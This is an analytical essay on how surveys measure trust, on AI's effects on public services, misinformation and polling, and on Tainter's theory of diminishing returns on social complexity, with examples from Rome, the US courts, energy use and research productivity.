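| World Values Survey | Saying that most people can be trusted | Over 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions | 2017–2022 round; next one under way |

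These percentages aren't comparable, partly because they cover different institutions. Gallup's American figure includes churches, banks and television news, and rests on a sample of 1,001 people, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). Edelman's index doesn't include courts or police. The OECD result also depends on the cut-off for trust. Another 15% of people chose 5, the midpoint, and counting them as trusting would raise the result from 40% to 55%.

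The United States didn't take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, put the same question to Americans in spring 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* puts trust at 27%, ten points above Pew's figure from the previous autumn. Some opinions may have changed in between, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording, because it is easier to give the government six out of ten than to say that it does the right thing most of the time.

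Wording may matter even more for trust in other people. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that in a 2023–24 poll, 34% of Americans said most people can be trusted, the same share as in 2018 and down from 46% in 1972. But Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that 55% said so in February 2025. Americans surely didn't become that much more trusting in a year or so. The long-running American question offers "you can't be too careful" as the alternative, while the newer one offers the harsher view that most people can't be trusted. A cautious person who thinks well of others could easily answer the two differently.

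Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly* quotes the World Values Survey's version of the question, which also has the cautious alternative "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Joining the World Values Survey's older figures to Pew's new ones would show a large recovery in trust that never happened. Comparisons within one survey are much safer. In Pew's 25 countries, the share who trust most people ranges from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden, a gap far too wide for wording to explain.

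Surveys differ on the direction of the global trend. *Social Cohesion and the Social Contract in Uncertain Times* (Justino and Samarin, 2024), a United Nations paper, finds a sharp worldwide decline in institutional trust, using the World Values Survey and regional polls. Gallup finds that in the median country, confidence in the government is about the same as twenty years ago, and confidence in courts and elections has risen. It treats the United States, Britain and France as exceptions. In the 18 countries with data from all three OECD surveys, trust in the national government changed little. It was 43.2% in 2021, dipped to 40.8% two years later and was back up to 42.7% by 2025.

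### Changes of government and fear of answering

Between May 2024 and September 2025, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from 22% to 17%. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, it fell from 35% to 9%, while among Republicans it rose from 11% to 26%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president during this period, and the government changed a good deal, but both parties were judging the same government and their trust moved in opposite directions. By June 2026, Gallup found Republicans 13 points more confident than Democrats in American institutions on average, and 70 points more confident in the presidency.

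An average hides the gap between the two parties. A government in an emergency needs cooperation from supporters of both, so the lower of the two parties' figures may be a better indicator. It was 73% in 1964, 52% just after the attacks of September 2001, and 9% in September 2025. Elections can also change the trust term in the political stress index without any change in the state's finances.

In authoritarian countries, people may be afraid to answer questions about trust honestly. Gallup's World Poll finds that a median of 62% of people in autocracies have confidence in their government, against 47% in liberal democracies and 41% in other democracies. Edelman's 2026 trust scores were highest in China and the United Arab Emirates, both at 80, and lowest in Japan, at 38. Gallup acknowledges that fear may explain part of the gap in its results, and in some countries it can't ask about confidence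 in government at all.

Gallup also points out that only 47% of people in autocracies have confidence in the honesty of their elections. If people were answering only out of fear, they would presumably have praised the elections too, so some of the support is probably real. This is fairly good evidence, though people may feel safer doubting an election than criticising whoever won it.

Researchers can reduce the effect of fear on survey answers to some extent with a list experiment. They give half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same four plus "I trust the government". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people trust the government, and nobody has had to reveal a personal opinion. If 85% say they trust the government when asked directly, fear may account for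 around 25 points of that figure. AI-based surveillance could make people more afraid to answer honestly, which would raise reported trust while real trust stayed the same or fell.

### Trust and COVID-19 in 177 countries

The best outside test of trust as an indicator comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues compared infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Because many countries tested few people, they used estimates based on deaths, hospital records and antibody surveys rather than relying on official case counts alone.

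The researchers first adjusted both outcomes for conditions that governments mostly can't change quickly. These included season, altitude, income and crowding for infections, and age, body weight and existing disease for deaths among the infected. They then compared the adjusted outcomes with 28 possible explanations, one at a time. With the usual 5% threshold, 28 tests would produce one or two false positives on average, so they used a much stricter threshold of 0.18%.

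Indexes of pandemic preparedness did not predict rates of infection or death, though later researchers have disputed this finding. Measures of health-care capacity did no better. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic ranked low on these scores but had low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Both kinds of trust predicted fewer infections. Trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation in infections between countries and interpersonal trust for 16.5%, compared with 4.2% for GDP per person. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if these links are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). For interpersonal trust, the estimate was 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). They estimated that there were 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide, so even a 12.9%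 reduction would have meant more than 400 million fewer infections.

Trust didn't predict the share of infected people who died. That is plausible if trust works by changing behaviour before people catch the virus, because survival after infection depended heavily on age. Trust in science, income inequality, democracy, populism and government effectiveness had no significant link with either outcome.

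How trust reduced infections is less clear. In richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, more trusting populations had higher vaccination rates. But trust was already linked with fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines arrived, so vaccination can't be the whole explanation. Bollyky and colleagues reported that reduced movement was linked with low corruption, but not with trust, so staying at home may not explain it either.

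Comparing countries can't show that trust caused the difference. Low interpersonal trust was closely correlated with inequality and corruption, and because the study tested its explanations one at a time, some of the effect attributed to trust may be due to honest government. Handling the pandemic well may also have increased people's trust in their leaders, since the trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and some took place during the pandemic. China, which reports very high trust, had the lowest estimated infection rate in the study, about 1 per 1,000, but it also sealed off whole cities.

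A pattern that holds across countries may not hold among people within one country. In April 2020, 36% of Republicans trusted the US federal government, compared with 18% of Democrats, yet Democrats were more likely to wear masks and, later, to get vaccinated. Many Democrats distrusted the president but listened to public health experts, so anyone relying on a single question about trust in the federal government would have wrongly expected Republicans to take more precautions.

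### AI decisions and chatbots in public services

AI could change trust by changing how governments treat people. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how many people were confident that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six good outcomes. 35% were confident of none. About 43% expected services better suited to their needs, and 42% expected lower costs. Fewer expected fair treatment (35%), openness about where agencies use AI (34%) or protection of their personal data (32%).

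These are expectations about a technology that many people haven't encountered in a government office, and up to a quarter gave neutral answers or said they didn't know. Within countries, people who trust the government tend to be more optimistic. But in Norway and Iceland, more than 40% have low confidence in the national government's use of AI, even though most people trust that government.

If AI improves a public service, trust may rise too. The OECD's statistical analysis links satisfaction with administrative services to 5.4 points more trust in the civil service and 4.1 points more in local government. Trust in the national government depends much more on whether people think it uses good evidence and considers future generations. A chatbot that renews passports in minutes might therefore increase trust in the passport office but have little effect on trust in the national government.

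Trust also depends on the kind of task. In an online experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki (2020) found that people had less initial trust in a government chatbot's answers about raising children than in its answers about sorting rubbish. That distinction seems sensible, since bad advice about a child can do much more harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the government less trustworthy using software much simpler than modern AI. From 2016, the scheme took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had told the benefits office. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the government could demand the benefits back. It later conceded that debts calculated this way were unlawful and repaid hundreds of thousands of people. Australians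 who then trusted the benefits office less were responding to a real change in its behaviour.

Confidence in the companies behind AI is low. Gallup found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies in June 2026, down from 32% in 2020. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in one year, and Gallup found no similar rise for any other institution. This looks like a real change in trust, but we can't tell how much of it AI caused, because the question also covers shops, phones and social media.

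Poorer people are more pessimistic about generative AI. In a 2025 poll of five countries, Edelman found that 54% of people on low incomes expected it to leave people like them behind, compared with 31% of those on high incomes. In the United States, the figures were 65% and 47%. Across the OECD, only 42% of people think their government would probably regulate a new technology such as AI appropriately, almost the same share as in 2023.

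### Fakes and corrections

AI-made video, audio and text may reduce people's trust in news even when it doesn't fool them. In an early experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a faked video of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to fool them, and the uncertain viewers then trusted news on social media less. That distrust may be well placed, but it becomes harmful if it spreads to genuine reports from reliable sources.

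Politicians can exploit the doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation regained some support, but the same claim didn't work against video. That difference may not last, because it presumably depended on people believing video is hard to fake.

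A society loses some of the benefit of well-placed distrust if voters can no longer hold dishonest politicians to account, even if average trust hardly changes. Fear of deception is already growing. Edelman found that 65% of people in 26 countries worry that foreign countries are deliberately putting falsehoods in their own country's media, up from 54% in 2021. The poll didn't distinguish AI-generated falsehoods from others.

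AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Average belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. The conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, which suggests that people responded to the content of the arguments and didn't just become more trusting.

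This improves the condition, since people ended up with more accurate beliefs, but the result depends on what the developers or users want the model to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government could use the same kind of conversation to talk people out of justified suspicions. Surveys would then show a real rise in trust, but the society would be worse at noticing its government's mistakes.

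### Survey answers written by AI

AI programs can already pose as people in opinion polls, which can change the results without changing what people think. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that invents a person, remembers that person's earlier answers and fills in online questionnaires. It passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

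Those polls were close, so few fake responses were needed to change who was leading. Shifting the result of a trust survey takes more, but not many more. Suppose that 47% of a country's people trust its institutions and that 60 of the survey's 1,200 responses come from programs that always choose a trusting answer. The reported figure rises to almost 50%. That rise is smaller than Edelman's margin of error for a single country, which is at least 3.3 points, so nobody would notice it. Programs that always picked the midpoint of the scale would instead lower the figure to about 45%, because Edelman doesn't count the midpoint as trust.

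The risk of AI-generated answers depends on how a survey finds its respondents. Edelman surveys people online, as the OECD does in most countries. The OECD mostly uses volunteers to fill quotas for age, sex and other characteristics, which makes it easier for fake respondents to get in. Pew recruits its American panel from randomly chosen home addresses, which keeps out most fake respondents, but real members can still ask a chatbot to fill in the form.

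Surveys that recruit people at random can still have low response rates. One of the Pew Research Center's 2025 surveys on trust had a cumulative response rate of 3%, according to its methodology notes. Pew adjusts its results for age, education, party and other traits, but people who distrust institutions may be less willing to join a panel. If fear of AI scams made suspicious people even less likely to respond, reported trust would rise because fewer of them were in the sample.

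AI could also change the link between trust and cooperation, even if surveys still measured trust accurately. For example, a wildfire might approach a town where few people trust the authorities and most residents ask a chatbot whether to leave. If the chatbot repeats the official order and they believe it, the town evacuates on time despite its low trust in government. If it relies on an outdated map and tells people to stay, even a town with high trust in government could fail to evacuate. To anticipate either result, a survey would have to ask people whose warning they would act on.

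## Diminishing returns on complexity

People can stop supporting a government they trust if it costs them more every year and does less for them. Joseph Tainter built his theory of collapse, which he defined as a loss of complexity, around this problem. He argues that adding specialised roles, organisations and rules eventually brings diminishing returns, with each addition costing at least as much as the one before but solving less. AI could make complex institutions cheaper to run, but it could also give them much more work.

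### How solving problems becomes too expensive

Tainter's *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* treats societies as organisations for solving problems. When a harvest fails or a neighbour invades, rulers usually add something, such as an irrigation office, a tax or a regiment. Farmers then have to feed more people who grow no food. This tends to be worth the expense at first, because societies try the cheap and easy solutions first. Later, much of the new spending only keeps things as they were. For example, a bigger army that holds the same border against a stronger enemy brings in no new land or taxes.

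Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, gives examples of diminishing returns from schools and farms. A Soviet study from 1924 found that each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5%. The third year added 8%, and the next three only 4% to 5% each. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers increased the milk yield per cow by 50% by milking through the winter and improving feed and hygiene, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%.

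The theory is about the marginal return, which is the benefit of the last unit added. The average return, total benefit divided by the number of units, falls more slowly and can look healthy long after further additions have stopped paying. Suppose a kingdom sets up offices to maintain its canals, and each office costs 10 tonnes of grain a year:

| Offices | Grain saved (tonnes) | Saved by the last office | Average per office | Left after paying for the offices |
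|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| 5 | 104 | 4 | 20.8 | 54 |
| 6 | 100 | −4 | 16.7 | 40 |

With five offices, the average office saves about twice what it costs. But the fifth saves only 4 tonnes, so the kingdom would be 6 tonnes better off without it. The sixth does actual harm, perhaps because its inspectors keep calling farmers away from their fields.

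If we plot the grain saved against the number of offices, the curve climbs steeply, flattens, peaks at five offices and then falls. Its slope is the marginal return. Six offices save the same amount as four, so the kingdom could close two, still save 100 tonnes and keep an extra 20 tonnes a year. Tainter draws the same curve for whole societies. Past the peak, a society gets no more from its institutions than it once got from fewer of them.

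A society needs its surplus most in a crisis. A drought that destroyed 57 tonnes would use up nearly all the surplus of a kingdom with four offices and exceed that of a kingdom with five or six. Tainter adds that such societies spend their savings on ordinary running costs, so a shock they could once have survived ruins them.

As taxes rise and roads decay, a province or a rich landowner may also do better by breaking away. Tainter therefore regards collapse as a way of economising, which can benefit farmers even if it is a disaster for officials.

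According to Tainter, a society in this condition needs "little more than sufficient passage of time" to collapse. That makes the theory hard to refute, because a society that is still standing may just have been lucky so far. He also allows that conquest or a new source of energy can support more complexity, as coal and oil have done in modern Europe. He thinks a state can collapse only in a power vacuum, because otherwise a stronger neighbour takes over and government continues. Most modern states have strong neighbours, so by his account poor returns on complexity should usually lead to military weakness and slow decline, and only rarely to collapse.

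### The later Roman Empire

Rome is Tainter's main case. Conquest paid well at first because Rome seized each new province's accumulated wealth. It then had to govern and garrison the province for centuries, using farm taxes that barely covered ordinary costs. In AD 64, Nero cut the silver in the main coin from 98% to 93% because he had to pay for a war in the east and rebuild the burnt capital. Later emperors kept cutting, and within two centuries the currency was worthless.

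Between 235 and 284, the Roman Empire had 26 legitimate emperors, perhaps 50 usurpers and almost constant war. Diocletian and Constantine responded by greatly enlarging the government. They doubled the army, raised taxes, dictated people's occupations and made villages liable for their members' taxes. Tainter argues that this brought in no new wealth and only preserved the empire. Peasants abandoned poor land or fled to powerful landowners, and the population never recovered from earlier plagues. In 476, Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

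Tainter's best evidence is a comparison of military shocks at different points in Rome's history. Rome withstood disasters against Hannibal in the third century BC, but its defeat at Hadrianople in AD 378 badly weakened it, even though the losses were smaller relative to the empire's size and wealth. Tainter says the invasions of the early fifth century were also smaller than some that emperors had beaten in the late third. If he is right, Rome had become less resilient, but the comparison doesn't show that expensive government was the reason.

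Some historians doubt that the empire was already failing. In an interview reposted as *Late Antiquity Saw a Trend in the Countryside* (2022), Peter Heather says he is convinced that the empire was not in irrevocable decline by the fourth century. His 2005 book *The Fall of the Roman Empire* puts much more weight on outside pressure, starting with the Huns. It also draws on archaeological surveys that found thriving farmland in many provinces in the fourth century, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that taxes had ruined the countryside.

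*Demographic-Structural Theory and the Roman Dominate* finds an early decline in the West, beginning around 350, but suggests that it came from infighting within an elite that had grown too large. A top-heavy society fits that explanation as well as it fits Tainter's, so we can't use evidence of heavy taxes to choose between them.

The eastern half of the Roman Empire is awkward for Tainter's theory because it inherited the same enlarged government and army, yet survived the fifth century. Tainter replies that Persia was strong enough to fill any power vacuum in the East, and that the eastern emperors developed their economy and improved their army. Both points are reasonable, but they mean complexity alone didn't determine which half fell.

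*How Civilizations Fall* describes the western decline as a series of steps over about 310 years, in which each crisis ended in a period of stability at a simpler level. If simplifying restores the return on complexity, as Tainter believes, it is also puzzling that none of these periods lasted.

Ross (1993), in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair*, argues that the usual signs of collapse, such as an abrupt loss of literacy, coinage and trade, don't fit the western empire at all. Ross traces the picture of sudden ruin partly to writers with something to gain. Monasteries, for example, often said that their founders had settled an empty wilderness, which helped them claim the land. This objection is stronger for Italy than for Britain, where towns and coins did disappear.

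Tainter's theory also needs to explain why Rome didn't just cut back, as the Byzantines eventually did. They halved military pay in 616 and again around 659, when they gave soldiers land to farm instead, and after 840 their empire nearly doubled in size. An anonymous reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten complains in *Your Book Review* that Tainter never pulls his scattered answers together. A farmer can give up the least rewarding work, but it is much harder for a government to drop an office or a benefit. People come to treat each new benefit as the minimum they are owed. Taxpayers look for loopholes, officials write rules to close them, and both sides hire more specialists.

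### A society of labourers and administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned the theory into a simulation. Their society has 400 members, each representing something like a family line, with random links between them. All of them start as labourers. Those with a link to at least one administrator become "coordinated" and produce more. At each step, total output is

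*E* = *R*(*N*<sub>L</sub> + *N*<sub>C</sub><sup>*φ*</sup>)

where *N*<sub>L</sub> is the number of uncoordinated labourers and *N*<sub>C</sub> the number of coordinated ones. *R* is a random number between 0 and 1 that represents that step's conditions. It is usually close to 1, but now and then it is much lower. The exponent *φ* is slightly above 1 and sets how much coordination helps. At 1.05, the value in the main example, 300 coordinated labourers produce 399 units instead of 300.

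When output per member falls below what the society needs, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most links. Administrators produce nothing, and in the basic version of the model they never become labourers again.

The first few administrators each coordinate many labourers, so output rises. Once nearly everyone is coordinated, adding an administrator only removes a labourer. If each member needs one unit, the equations imply a point of no return at about 100 administrators. The other 300 members then produce just under the 400 units needed, even in perfect conditions, so there is a shortage at every step, and each shortage adds another administrator until nobody is left to produce anything.

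Schunck and colleagues found that a society can put this off by making administrators more effective (raising *φ*) or by letting members switch roles at random. Random switching makes collapse very unlikely once each member has more than a 1-in-400 chance of switching at each step. But a society that survives in this model can still be in very poor condition. In one long-lasting run, slightly more than half the members were administrators, and the society produced about half of what it needed.

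Nobody in the model starves, leaves or rebels. The society also can't store anything, so the model omits the loss of reserves, which is central to Tainter's account. The society's only deliberate response to a shortage is to appoint another administrator. Schunck and colleagues defend this rule by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify on purpose, but the rule builds collapse into the model, much as the HANDY model's assumptions do. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) links Tainter's theory to a different simple model, which represents society as a chain of energy stocks.

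### What could measure complexity today

Schunck and colleagues measure complexity by the number of administrators, and acknowledge that evidence on how real societies' complexity changes is scarce. There are several candidates for a modern measure:

| Measure | Why it might work | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators' share of workers | Counts people who coordinate others | Falls if an agency moves the same work to contractors |
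| Volume of law | Counts rules | A long, clear law can be easier to follow than a short, vague one |
| Compliance cost | Closest to what Tainter means by cost | Often relies on estimates from firms that want fewer rules |
| Energy use | Puts all costs in one unit | Better machines lower it without simplifying anything |

AI could change some of these indicators without making a society simpler. If software replaced half the clerks in a tax office, the administrators' share would fall, but the tax code would be just as long.

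Complexity has no agreed unit, so researchers can invent their own. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) estimates complexity "in arbitrary units" from the timing of 14 milestones since humans domesticated fire, with AI as the latest. By this estimate, complexity is peaking around now and will soon decline, but a different list of milestones could give a different answer.

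Measuring the benefits is harder still. A good flood agency's main achievement is preventing floods, but nobody can observe the same country without the agency to see how many it prevented. Different benefits, such as a safe bridge and a fair trial, have no obvious common unit, so they can't be added up. People also disagree about whose benefits should count, for example whether to include a secret police force's value to a dictator.

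Tainter's work on medicine shows how hard it is to measure returns on complexity. He divides American life expectancy by health spending as a share of national output, and finds that this index of productivity fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. But the index falls whenever the spending share grows faster than life expectancy. If a country doubled the share and life expectancy rose from 60 to 75, the index would fall by 37.5%, yet most people would still think the extra fifteen years were worth the money. The index also measures average returns, while Tainter's theory is about marginal returns. Another of his examples, falling output per researcher, has been studied much more.

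### What public agencies have saved with AI

Suppose AI halved the grain needed to run each canal office, from 10 tonnes to 5. A kingdom with four offices would have 80 tonnes left over instead of 60. If AI also doubled the number of petitions each office had to answer, each office could need 10 tonnes again, and the gain would disappear.

Most of the evidence from real agencies is staff's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. In a smaller trial in Pennsylvania, 175 state employees reported saving 95 minutes on each day they used ChatGPT.

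Saving time raises the return on administration only if an agency then does more or costs less. Britain's Department for Business and Trade looked for this effect in its Copilot trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Staff may have spent the time on work that nobody measured, or on work of little value, such as writing longer emails. These trials mostly tested 2024 tools, which are far weaker than today's, so they probably understate how much time AI could save now.

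### AI and the US federal courts

The US federal courts offer the best evidence that AI can add to an institution's work. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases since 2005. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

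The increase was steep in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and close to zero in fields that need sustained expertise, such as patents. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports one law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025.

Each case also creates more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of every motion, response, order and hearing, in the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9. There were also more of these cases, so their total entries per court rose 158%. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a man who used ChatGPT and Claude to file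 a new complaint with 50 additional documents after a judge had dismissed his case. The court had to read and catalogue every document before the judge dismissed the case again.

To see whether people were using AI to write complaints, Shah and Levy ran 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. After that, the share it flagged rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

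Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that none of this proves AI caused the increase in self-represented filings. The filings started rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and household debt was growing over the same period. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, without AI. In 2025, the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves.

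Shah and Levy say they haven't identified a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same criticism as Georgetown, pointing out that nobody has shown how many of these cases would have stayed out of court without AI.

The debt explanation is seriously weak because people sued over debts are defendants, and the increase is among plaintiffs. Plaintiffs short of money would probably ask the court to waive its filing fee, but Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. The size of the earlier increase is also uncertain, since Law360 cites court figures showing a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Weaker federal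 enforcement could well explain some of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the 2024 financial year. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, though nobody knows how much.

Georgetown also objects to the detector because Pangram is proprietary, the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite didn't include legal documents, and AI detectors in general have wrongly flagged writing by people who use English as a second language. The 800 older complaints answer this fairly well, because they are legal documents and Pangram flagged only one. Georgetown adds that detectors often miss paraphrased AI text, but that would make 18% an underestimate. Georgetown mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as filed by people without lawyers. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so the 18% isn't an estimate of how many people without lawyers use AI.

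Cohen-Sasson also found a large rise, using a different method. He scored complaints from self-represented litigants in two categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases, for uniform sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI overuses. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

Measured by settlements, the courts' extra work seems to have brought mildly diminishing returns. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose about 130%, from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while docket entries rose 158%. Settlements per docket entry therefore fell by about 10%, and the added entries brought about 17% fewer settlements each than the earlier ones had. These estimates are rough, partly because the settlement figures are national and the docket figures come from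 54 of the 94 district courts.

Cohen-Sasson notes that, apart from any settlement, people may value being heard even when they lose. But although complaints with signs of AI writing had more legal citations, judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI seems to make a complaint look more professional without making the case stronger.

So far, cases take no longer to finish than before. The courts must be absorbing the work through spare capacity or extra effort, the kind of reserve that Tainter thinks complex societies use up. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to lower courts, or to a new court that would sort them mostly with AI. That could help, unless litigants used the same tools to file still more. Tainter calls arms races the classic example of diminishing returns on complexity, because rivals quickly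 match each other's spending and neither gains a lasting advantage.

### The electricity AI uses

AI also needs energy, which in Tainter's theory is the basic requirement for any complexity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, but the agency expects AI to be the main reason for the growth. In the United States, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected between 6.7% and 12% for 2028.

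Writing a single document with AI takes very little energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. A complaint that took 100 such requests would use 24 watt-hours, about as much as an electric kettle uses in a minute. AI agents that work for hours use far more, but the main burden of a court filing is still the time people have to spend reading it.

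The total matters more for resilience, because power that data centres use in a heatwave isn't available for hospitals and air conditioning. If contracts required data centres to shut down in an emergency, the power they normally use would act as a reserve. This would work only if the country could manage without the AI for a few hours, which gets harder as more public services rely on it.

More efficient chips may not reduce AI's total electricity use. Tainter (2011) argues in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that societies usually grow more complex because they have problems to solve, and that this complexity then forces them to use more resources, so conservation alone is not enough. If each AI task needed half the electricity but people ran three times as many tasks, consumption would rise by 50%. A large new supply of cheap energy would make that growth easier to afford, and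 AI companies now have a strong reason to pay for such a supply.

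## Research productivity

Research productivity is the amount of useful new ideas or measured progress a society gets per unit of research effort. Research is the best place to test for diminishing returns on complexity because both effort and output leave records. For example, anyone can look up how many engineers worked on computer chips and how many transistors they fitted onto each one, whereas the floods that an agency prevented can't be observed.

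Research productivity also matters because innovation can delay diminishing returns in the rest of society, which gets harder if invention takes more and more resources. Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky (2012), in *Productivity of Invention*, point out that many economists and politicians assume innovation will stay as productive as it has recently been, and rely on it to solve climate and resource problems. Based on American patent data, they suggest that this optimism may be unwarranted.

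### Patents per inventor

*Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) compares the number of US patents with the number of inventors. Between 1974 and 2005, patents per inventor fell by about 22%, while the average team grew by about 48%. Tainter's explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first, and later ones need larger teams of narrower specialists.

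Larger teams alone would have reduced patents per inventor by about 32%. The actual fall was smaller, so each inventor must have worked on roughly 15% more patents than before.

However, the number of patents is a poor measure of progress. A patent for a new antibiotic counts the same as a patent for a slightly different bottle cap. Companies may also have started naming people as inventors for smaller contributions, which would lower patents per inventor even if research were as productive as ever.

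### Moore's law with 18 times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoid counting patents in their main cases by measuring progress directly. They define

research productivity = growth rate of ideas / effective number of researchers

The growth rate of ideas is the yearly percentage improvement in what the research aims to improve, such as crop yields or the economy's output from given inputs. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so spending on equipment also counts as research effort.

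Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 41% a year, and it stayed roughly steady for decades:

| | Early 1970s | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in chip density | 41% | 41% |
| Effective researchers (early 1970s = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per unit of effort, in percentage points | 41 | 2.3 |

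Research productivity in chips halved about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues find that across the American economy it fell by about 5% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double about every fourteen years just to keep growth steady.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the work, questions whether steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions by 2014. Density rose about three-million-fold over those years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher, rose more than 100,000-fold. It declined when measured by percentage growth, the natural choice for anyone interested in economic growth.

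Ideas can get harder to find without progress stopping, as the blog post *Draft for comment* argues. Chips, for example, kept improving. Tainter's worry is that a society can't keep doubling its research effort forever without taking people and money from something else.

### The case that returns have risen

In private firms, measured research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year. Managers should have noticed such a decline, but Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that American companies increased their research spending. The paper uses Census Bureau records on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual factories and other sites, to examine how each site's productivity depended on its parent firm's research spending a year earlier.

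The relationship between research spending and productivity became stronger over time. Doubling research spending was associated with about 0.7% higher productivity in the period up to 1991, and about 1.3% from 2008 to 2018. This association could arise because successful firms spend more on research, so Ando and colleagues also estimated it using only the spending that tax credits would predict, and found a similar trend.

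They then estimated the return on research:

*ρ* = *β* × *R*/*K*

Here *β* is the percentage rise in output that goes with a 1% rise in research, *R* is the firm's revenue, and *K* is its stock of knowledge from past research. The return *ρ* is the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of that stock. It rose from 8.8 cents in the first period to 23.5 cents in the last if knowledge loses 15% of its value each year, and from 16 cents to 48.3 cents if it loses 30%.

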